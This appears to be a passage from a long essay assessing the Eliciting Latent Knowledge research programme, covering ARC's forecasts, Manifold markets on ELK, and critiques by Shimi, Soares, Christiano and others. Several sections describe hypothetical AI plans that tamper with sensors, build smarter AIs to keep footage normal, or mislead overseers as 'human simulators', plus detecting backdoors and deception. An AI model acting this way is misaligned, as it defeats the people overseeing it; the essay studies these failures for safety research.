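Whether the experiments and theorems so far count as a success depends partly on what people expected of ELK research, and some wrote their expectations down. ARC gave itself until the end of 2022. In October 2022, two alignment researchers, Jacob Pfau and Leo Gao, each promised to judge the state of ELK four years later.

### ARC's forecast for the end of 2022

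In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would be well on the way to solving ELK, or at least to understanding what makes it so difficult. They thought many promising approaches were still unexplored and saw little reason yet to think they were stuck.

This was a fairly easy test to pass, because either a solution or a well-understood failure would count. It also had no judge and no stated probability. Christiano separately estimated a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change the picture. That sounds less confident, but it was for a more demanding result.

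The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a lot of work before the deadline. In a follow-up to the report, it restated proposals by four other people and gave one or two counterexamples to each. It then held the prize contest and published the contest's list of nine features of a hard case. In November 2022, ARC published its plan for mechanistic anomaly detection and its first paper on heuristic arguments. Burns and colleagues' consistency method appeared in December, though it came from outside ARC and wasn't aimed at the worst case.

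None of this gave the owner of the vault a usable method, since the November plan was a new direction but only a plan. ARC did better on the second half of its forecast, because the nine features describe quite precisely why the strategies people had tried failed. But they don't explain why a whole class of strategies must fail. Friedl and colleagues explained this for training on feedback alone, but only in June 2026, three and a half years after the deadline. I think it would be generous to call the forecast half met.

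Outsiders also made a narrower forecast about ARC's contest. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's probability estimates, ran the question *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022) from 16 to 30 January 2022, while people could still enter the contest. The 25 forecasters gave a 31% chance. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and Metaculus resolved the question as "No" on 9 March.

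This is the only one of these forecasts whose outcome is known, and we can learn little from it about the forecasters' skill. An event with a 31% chance fails to happen about seven times in ten, so "No" was the likelier outcome whether the right probability was the forecasters' 31% or only 5%.

### Betting on somebody's future opinion

A prediction market lets people buy and sell shares that pay out if the answer to a question is yes, so the price of a share serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. If a share that pays 1 costs 0.31, someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 0.19 by buying it, and such purchases push the price up. On Manifold, the site that hosted most of the questions about ELK, people bet with play money called mana, and whoever posts a question usually decides ("resolves") the answer.

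The idea of using such markets to judge alignment research came from John Wentworth's complaint, in *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* (2022), that nearly all the AI questions on these sites were about how soon AI would reach some level of ability. Such timelines hardly affected his day-to-day work. He wanted to know what he would later wish he had paid more attention to, and what he should have dropped sooner. In the comments, he suggested that researchers write down questions about how they would rank various topics in a few years, commit to answering them, and let others bet on the answers.

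A forum user called tailcalled acted on this by creating a series of questions about research programmes. Wentworth recommended asking several narrower questions about each, such as how tractable it seemed and how useful it had been for later work. But tailcalled could open only five markets for free and understood that Manifold didn't allow rankings, so tailcalled asked one broad question about each programme.

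One example is the Manifold market *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved...*, for which tailcalled promised to decide by October 20, 2026 whether the programme had produced any important good results. Natural abstractions is Wentworth's programme, based on the idea that any sufficiently capable way of thinking will arrive at many of the same simple concepts. If that is right, ontology mismatch should be less severe than ARC feared.

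Pfau, then a PhD student at New York University, copied part of this wording for his Manifold question about ELK, *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has...*. He promised to judge whether the programme had "achieved something important" by the same date. He said he would probably ask researchers in the area for advice unless the answer was obvious, and named Christiano and Jacob Hilton as examples. Both know the work well, but they are also leading figures at ARC, so they have a stake in the answer.

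Gao asked almost the reverse in Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*. The question was whether researchers would still need a solution to whatever people then considered the hard parts of ELK, so "yes" is the disappointing answer. He also posted a question about worst-case ELK, but its criteria, price and outcome could not be found.

A later Manifold question, *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, concerned only ARC's newer approach and is due to resolve on January 1, 2027. Its creator listed several outcomes that would count as success and promised not to bet, because the decision would be somewhat subjective.

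### What would count

The tests differ most in how they treat partial results:

| Test | Who judges | What counts as success | What doesn't | If the problem comes to seem much less important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's forecast | Nobody named | Significant progress towards a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pfau's question | Pfau, probably with advice | Important good results since October 2022. A refined version of an existing proposal, shown to solve ELK, would very likely be enough | Better scores on his planned benchmark, which would very likely be insufficient | "No", the same answer as if the programme had achieved nothing |
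| Gao's question | Gao, with advice in unclear cases | A worst-case solution that is fairly easy to use, conclusive evidence that ELK will stay easy or unnecessary up to at least superhuman AI, or a shift to a much simpler subproblem | ELK looks easy in some current models, a solution is too costly to use, or a more general problem absorbs ELK | "No", the same answer as if somebody had solved ELK |
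| Heuristic arguments | The question's author | For example, a scalable detector of anomalies, or a formal theory that a large AI lab calls central to some of its research | Mathematics with no direct use for alignment, or a detector that works only in toy settings | Not stated |

Pfau excluded scores on the benchmark he was building to measure how hard ELK is for language models and for code generation. He expected that a method could beat the standard techniques of the time on it and still not deserve a "yes". Those techniques were training on people's ratings of a model's answers and having the model reason in writing before it answers. His exclusion covers only his own benchmark, but he would presumably have been as strict about others, so the probes that recovered most of the truth from "quirky" models would probably not have satisfied him on their scores alone.

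Under Gao's criteria, ELK is still a major problem if it turns out to be easy in some current models but there is no strong reason to expect the same in much more powerful ones. Successful experiments on current models are therefore not enough to show that the problem is no longer major without an argument that the results will carry over to those more powerful models.

Another user, Charles Foster, asked what Gao would do if nobody had solved worst-case ELK or shown that it was unnecessary, but Gao no longer thought alignment depended on it. Foster was thinking of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older proposal for what an AI should ultimately aim at, which had fallen out of favour. Gao replied that he would resolve "No", but that he would need a lot of evidence to change his mind about ELK's importance. If that evidence was weak, he would defer "extra-hard" to people who still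 considered ELK crucial.

### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Work on ELK might convince researchers that the main difficulty is somewhere else, and they might then do well on the new problem. A trader raised a similar case about natural abstractions with tailcalled, who answered that pointing to a good new direction would also count as an important achievement, unless it seemed unrelated to the programme. To check, tailcalled would probably ask the researcher whether the programme had provided important insights behind the change.

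ELK research would get a "yes" under tailcalled's rule. Pfau would answer "no" to a question with nearly the same wording, because solving ELK would have turned out to matter much less than he thought in 2022. Their answers would differ only because their rules differ, since both could agree on what researchers had found and why they moved on.

The case isn't far-fetched, as ARC no longer presents ELK as its goal. But Pfau's rule depends on whether solving ELK has become unimportant, and ARC's move to explaining neural networks more generally doesn't mean that it has.

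Similarly, a headline answer could easily mislead without its reason. Pfau's "no" doesn't necessarily mean that the programme produced nothing, nor does Gao's "no" necessarily mean that anyone solved the problem.

### Prices set by a handful of people

Archived copies of the questions record these prices:

| Question | Date of copy | Chance of "yes" | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
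| Pfau: something important achieved? | 20 September 2024 | 66% | 12 | 277 |
| Pfau: same question | 30 October 2025 | 31% | 14 | 2,357 |
| Gao: still a major problem? | July 2025 | 74% | 30 | 1,117 |
| Gao: same question | 6 December 2025 | 74% | 30 | 1,117 |
| Heuristic arguments: substantial advance? | September 2025 | 26% | 5 | 51 |
| tailcalled: natural abstractions | September 2024 | 27% | 29 | 6,192 |

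The fall in the price of Pfau's question may not reflect a broad loss of confidence, because one or two people with firm views could have caused it. An earlier copy of the Manifold page, from when the price was higher, shows that twelve people had traded a total of 277 mana, at a time when Manifold gave new users 1,000 mana for free. Over the next 13 months, the number of traders rose by only two, while the amount traded rose by about 2,080 mana.

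Gao's question had more traders, but the July and December 2025 copies of its Manifold page show the same price, number of traders and amount of mana. It seems that nobody traded for months, so the 74% can't reflect anything published in the second half of 2025 or the results of 2026.

Even the busier question on natural abstractions attracted little attention. One user added money to encourage betting, complained that it didn't seem to be working, and was tempted to push the price to an extreme to see whether anyone would notice. By June 2026, according to a listing on Accrue, the question stood at 13% with 31 traders.

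Another reason not to read these prices as estimates of scientific progress is that the traders were predicting what a particular person would think, which also depends on that person's standards. Someone who offered to bet as much as 50,000 mana against natural abstractions wanted to talk to tailcalled first about how tailcalled currently felt. That conversation would be a sensible way to improve the chances of winning the bet, but it has little to do with studying the research.

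The judges may have bet on the questions they were to resolve. Gao's Manifold reply explaining how he would resolve his question carries a label showing that he had bet on "yes". Because the bets use play money, he had little incentive to favour his own side, and his promise to defer to other researchers also makes bias less likely. But whoever wrote the heuristic arguments question chose an arrangement that better avoided this conflict of interest.

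### After the deadline

October 20, 2026 has passed, but no resolution of Pfau's or Gao's question could be found, nor any reasons from either of them. The last recorded prices are 31% from October 2025 and 74% from December 2025.

Under Gao's written criteria, the answer is fairly clearly "yes", meaning that ELK is still a major problem. Nobody has published a worst-case solution, and the experiments with planted knowledge are the kind of evidence from current models that he said wouldn't be enough. ARC's change of direction is harder to classify. One trader asked whether mechanistic anomaly detection would count as the "substantially simpler subproblem" that leads to a "no", and the only reply noted that the plan relied on heuristic arguments. Explaining how whole networks work doesn't look simpler than ELK, so I expect the answer to remain "yes" despite this shift. Gao could still have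 decided that alignment no longer depends on ELK.

Pfau's answer is much harder to guess, because his criteria leave any result between a better benchmark score and a full solution to his judgement. The impossibility theorem is one such result. It clarifies the problem, which would have counted under ARC's forecast, but Pfau asked for important *good* results. The theorem could qualify if "good" means well done, though probably not if it means encouraging, since it proves that a large class of strategies can't guarantee honesty.

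His record offers a small clue, since he has resolved another of his questions "No" despite considering its topic very important. Pfau had asked whether in 2025 he would think that alignment research should focus on AI systems that automate AI research. He decided against it on Manifold because he doubted that the topic could usefully absorb as many researchers as interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Pfau, who later joined the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, has also written that AI questions resolve much less neatly on Manifold and Metaculus than on Polymarket, a real-money site where he guessed that fewer than 5% were contentious.

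The heuristic arguments question has a few weeks left. One of its conditions for a "no" is a detector that works in toy settings but can't find backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in Llama 2, a 2023 language model. ARC hasn't got that far, since by Christiano's account it can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Its efficient estimates for random networks are a mathematical advance, but they would justify a "yes" only on a generous reading of another condition, which requires a method of verifying models that is the best available "in some important respect". A public statement by Christiano that the research had substantially advanced alignment would also be enough for a "yes", even though he runs the organization again.

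## What researchers concluded afterwards

Several researchers wrote down why they thought the research programme had succeeded or failed. Some judged ARC's 2021 report as a piece of research, including three users who reviewed it for LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, about a year after it came out.

### What readers valued in the report

All three reviewers praised it, mostly for its method and its effect on newcomers. One reviewer had entered the prize contest soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and most valued seeing how the builder and the breaker worked. ELK was one of the main topics among alignment researchers there in January and February 2022, and some held weekend retreats about it. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite plausibly more than 500, including a friend who came to Berkeley to work on ELK and later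 became a research resident at Anthropic.

The same reviewer thought the report read like a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. People kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, where the predictor would come from, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent. So much attention to ELK may also have reduced independent thinking about other problems.

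The second reviewer called the report one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, and praised ARC's excellent packaging of an old problem. As far as this reviewer knew, ELK was still unsolved, but having so many people work on it at once had given a better idea of how fast such research moves. The third reviewer gave up on the report after a few pages but still considered it a model of how to present a concrete problem, and recommended that newcomers read Christiano's essay on his research methodology instead.

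None of the three reviewers credited ARC with a solution or identified a strategy that had come close to one. Their reviews are good evidence that the report drew people into the field, but much weaker evidence about whether its ideas were right, particularly since one reviewer hadn't finished reading it.

### Would honest answers be enough?

ARC thought there was a good chance that a powerful AI would be safe to use if it answered plain questions honestly, because the vault's owner could then reject dangerous plans and leave the harder questions for later.

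In early 2022, Adam Shimi, working with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, described cases in which even a perfect direct translator could mislead the person relying on it. Suppose a plan permanently feeds every sensor the readings it would have had if the vault had done nothing. A predictor that only has to forecast sensor readings no longer has to track the real diamond. To save computation, it can reuse its variable for the real diamond to track the one on the screen. The translator converts that variable faithfully and answers that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief has taken it.

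The owner can still catch this by asking about the sensors, because the predictor had to know about the tampering before it could stop following the diamond. Shimi's next case makes that harder. The plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what this AI will do, only that the footage will look normal. (Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move either, but can predict who will win.)

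| What the plan does | What the predictor may stop tracking | Question that would expose the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds the sensors false readings for good | The real diamond | Has anybody tampered with the sensors? |
| Builds a smarter AI that keeps the footage normal | Everything that AI does, including any tampering | Does the plan build an AI that could tamper with the sensors? |

Shimi didn't think such lazy predictors were especially likely, and each case had a question that would reveal the problem. But he worried that there might be many more cases like these, each needing a question that nobody had thought to ask.

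A commenter replied that ELK is meant to reveal only what the model knows, and that a model that doesn't know where the diamond is can't use its location against anyone. But Shimi was thinking of a separate planner that might know things the predictor doesn't. The commenter agreed that this looked hopeless in the worst case, for the same reason that plagiarism is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text. The commenter had pictured one network with separate outputs for predicting, planning and reporting, so that the reporter could read nearly everything the planner used. Shimi concluded that he had shown ELK to be hard when people have no access to the planner, a condition that isn't in ARC's report.

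The SmartVault chooses its plans with a separate search. Even without having any knowledge, that search can cause trouble by finding plans that make the predictor lose track of the diamond. ARC's case for narrow ELK therefore also requires that either the owner asks the right questions or the reporter can read both the predictor and whatever produced the plan.

### Soares and Christiano on sudden gains in ability

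In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader objection in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. He considers this the hard part of alignment and judges each research plan by whether it addresses this problem.

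Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK, so he argued with an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the plan. In his version, a reporter warns people as soon as the main AI starts to consider deception. A third system then uses this information to bring out the bad behaviour in training, where gradient descent can remove it. Soares raised three problems:

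1. The AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, just as people's technical knowledge built up in their culture and not in their genes. Further training might then fail to correct the AI quickly enough.
2. The AI's concepts may suddenly become unreadable. Somebody who had scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might have learned to decode hunger and vision, and still have been lost when one species began to think about topology.
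3. If the reporter does keep up, it must be able to understand an alien mind. It may then go through a sharp left turn of its own, and people would need some way to keep it honest.

Soares wrote that an AI that predictably answered its operators' questions truthfully would be an enormous advance, but he didn't see how ELK would lead to one.

Christiano answered in the comments that most of this was too vague to help. He listed other ways an AI might gain abilities: it might search for good strategies internally, patterns of thought might compete within it, it might reason about how to think better, or it might invent new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but didn't see why any would be fatal. ARC aimed to keep the reporter up to date throughout training, so that if it was honest before a small change to the model, people could find an honest one afterwards. He read the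 second objection as little more than a statement that ELK might be impossible. He wanted a description of the computation the AI would be doing when the reporter failed.

Another commenter supplied something close to that. A language model whose weights never change could write hypotheses into a file, test them, and record what worked, perhaps in a code of its own. It could become much more capable without further training, while the reporter's weights also stayed frozen. The reporter wouldn't necessarily fail, because the model has to read its notes to use them, and its activations then contain the information. But the reporter would have to translate concepts that didn't exist when it was trained. This scenario is a better argument for Soares's position than his own analogies, because ARC could turn it into a test case.

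The two also agreed on more than was apparent in the exchange. Soares approved of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions because Wentworth was trying to identify an AI's concepts in a way that still works when the AI changes how it describes the world. This goal is very close to ontology identification, which ARC treated as a central part of ELK.

Others doubted that the problem was broad enough to deserve so much work. *ELK shaving*, a LessWrong post from May 2022, takes its title from "yak shaving", an endless series of small tasks that somebody has to finish before starting the real one. A reader who disagreed pointed out that the diagrams in ARC's report only make the idea concrete, and that much of the report explains why simple strategies fail. The reader also argued that ELK sets an upper limit on how much interpretability could achieve.

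### Does ELK collapse into other problems?

A logician on the Alignment Forum argued that ELK reduces to automating either science or interpretability. The logician assumed for the sake of argument that training always produces an honest translator, a reporter that only matches words to parts of the predictor and never alters what the predictor represents as true or false. The logician argued that even this reporter could be useless.

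In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word, and many interpretations can make the same sentences true. Training searches for one that makes the teacher's answers true. It might match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, or to its representation of eggs if that fit the answers better.

More data removes most accidental matches. In an invented example, the predictor has a billion yes-or-no nodes, and the wrong ones vary at random from clip to clip. After $k$ labelled clips, the number of wrong nodes that still match every label is about

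$$\frac{10^9}{2^k}.$$

The expected number of nodes that match the labels by chance is about 950 after 20 clips and less than 0.001 after 40. But any node that represents what the teacher will conclude matches the labels however many clips there are. A reporter that uses such a node as its meaning for "diamond" is a human simulator, although it also meets the definition of an honest translator.

The logician's main example, the "Gödelizer", doesn't need such a node. It first works out what the teacher would say, then finds an interpretation of the predictor that makes this true. The name comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. His theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular predictor can supply such an interpretation. But if the reporter can redefine its words for every question, it needs only one node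 that is on and one that is off.

This shows that making a reporter's answers true under some interpretation isn't enough to pick out the intended meanings. It doesn't refute ARC, whose direct translator uses those meanings by definition. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* approaches the same difficulty by comparing beliefs to maps. A map has a scale and a key that relate it to the land, and a belief needs a similar correspondence to the world, which is hard to define. The logician expects trouble for translation methods that rely mainly on comparing causal structures, including some of Demski's proposals, because two different systems can share a structure. Without labels, somebody could mistake a model of the solar system for a model of an atom.

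The logician then considers two solutions. Developers could try to train the reporter to say what is really in the vault, but finding that out requires scientific investigation, which takes far more work than translation. It could also defeat the purpose, because a reporter that corrects the predictor's mistakes no longer tells people what the predictor believes. The logician prefers to have the reporter describe the predictor's beliefs whether or not they are true. To train such a reporter, interpretability experts would explain small and large pieces of the predictor, and the reporter would learn to do the same. The experts would start early in the predictor's training and record each concept as it appeared, much as historians can trace the name "Neptune" to the planet's naming in 1846.

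The first half of this dilemma is a weak objection to ARC's definition, which counts a wrong answer as a failure only if the model unambiguously knows better. Friedl and colleagues later drew the same distinction between truthful and honest answers. But the logician is right that several of ARC's strategies moved towards doing science, since they tried to give the people who label the clips more and more knowledge.

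The second half is more persuasive, and ARC later turned to explaining networks, preferably while they train. But a reporter that learns from experts can also learn to imitate them. If the experts misread part of the predictor, training rewards the reporter for repeating the mistake, as the logician concedes. The reporter is then still a human simulator, but one that simulates experts. ELK therefore doesn't reduce to interpretability, because anyone who automates interpretability this way has to solve ELK again.

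The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes real progress in interpretability research, such as editing individual facts in a model's memory and extracting millions of features from commercial models. But according to the agenda, it is still challenging to turn a model's internal representations into concepts that people understand.

Another example from the logician challenges ARC's claim that narrow answers are enough. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a vault from that year holds jadeite, which later turns out to be the one that matters, and the AI plans to turn it into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade is still there, "yes" is correct. A better reporter would add that the answer leaves out something beyond her concepts. But a very advanced predictor might trigger this warning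 almost every time. She would then have to trust the AI blindly or restrict it to plans that human experts could have followed.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

The LessWrong reviewer who had entered the contest found it strange to reject a proposal because of a single counterexample. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the risk, even if the best improved the chance of an honest reporter by only 2%. ARC's reasons for its standard did not convince the reviewer, who wanted to know what ARC would do if very powerful AI were two years away.

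ARC's report contains part of an answer, the emergency plan in which Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters and heed a warning from any one of them. However, their game gives no reason to expect this plan to work. Learning that every method fails somewhere also does little to help a developer who has to choose one.

Wentworth made nearly the opposite objection in the discussion of Soares's post. He argued that finding a faithful, concrete version of a problem may be the hard part, and that researchers who repair one specific failure after another can miss the pattern behind those failures. He thought ARC was ignoring evidence because it didn't yet know how to make that evidence precise. He compared this to insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is over.

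Christiano replied that "concrete" doesn't mean "formal". He argued that people learn about the deeper problem by working on known attacks, even though a cryptographer who stops attackers from secretly relaying messages hasn't made the internet secure. If there is a general pattern, he said, people should be able to point to it in a particular case. He also agreed with another commenter that much of the dispute depended on how well anybody understood the problem.

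Later work partly supports each of them. The breaker's individual cases did lead to a general result, a theorem by Friedl and colleagues about the failure that ARC had described using examples of thieves and cameras. But the theorem came more than four years later, and it covers only training on feedback.

Christiano later identified a more basic way that ARC's 2021 strategies could fail. They all depend on finding a training objective under which honesty scores well, which helps only if gradient descent can learn to recognize tampering. Similarly, if no fast test for prime numbers existed, rewarding a network for identifying primes wouldn't produce one. If telling tampering apart from a safe diamond is that hard, the strategies are "complete non-starters", however well their penalties work.

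### Verdicts on the results

The broadest survey of the field describes more than it grades. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts the work into research agendas. It has separate entries for extracting latent knowledge and for the heuristic explanations that ARC is pursuing:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Works counted |
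|---|---|---|
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Sparse coding (splitting activations into features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |

By these estimates, research on latent knowledge is active but small, and ARC's part of it is smaller still. Neither agenda is in the survey's "graveyard" of inactive work. The compilers warn that they aren't specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. After publication, a reader found that some titles in an unrelated entry didn't exist, and the compilers corrected them. The numbers are therefore only a rough guide to effort and don't measure success.

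The list of works also reflects a change in the subject, since four of the titles under latent knowledge mention lying or deception. ARC's human simulator is a different problem, because it can mislead people without any plan to deceive them. Arb Research lists a single critique under the latent-knowledge entry, about what researchers need to settle before they can build a deception detector. It lists Matolcsi's criticism under ARC's entry.

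The survey lists Cywiński and colleagues first among researchers extracting latent knowledge, and their experiments are central to the case that the field has produced something important. Before 2022, people argued about hidden knowledge mostly through thought experiments. Researchers can now test their methods on models with known secrets. In May 2025, Cywiński and colleagues presented their first results as a step towards getting secret knowledge out of language models. Friedl and colleagues' proof is another important result for those who count a clear account of the difficulty as progress.

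In the most direct criticism, Farquhar and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing unsupervised methods for discovering latent knowledge were insufficient, and proposed checks that any later method should pass. Their conclusion has held up well in the harder tests of 2026. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) applied a harsher standard to alignment research in general, starting its review of the field with Christiano and ARC. It found very little work that both addressed the core difficulties and included a plan for solving them within five years.

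Neither the experiments nor the theorem resolves that complaint. The experiments used secrets that researchers had planted and could already check, and the theorem doesn't provide a working method. The sceptics have the better case if "important" means a method that the vault's owner could rely on, but their case is weaker against the claim that researchers now know much more precisely what such a method would have to do.
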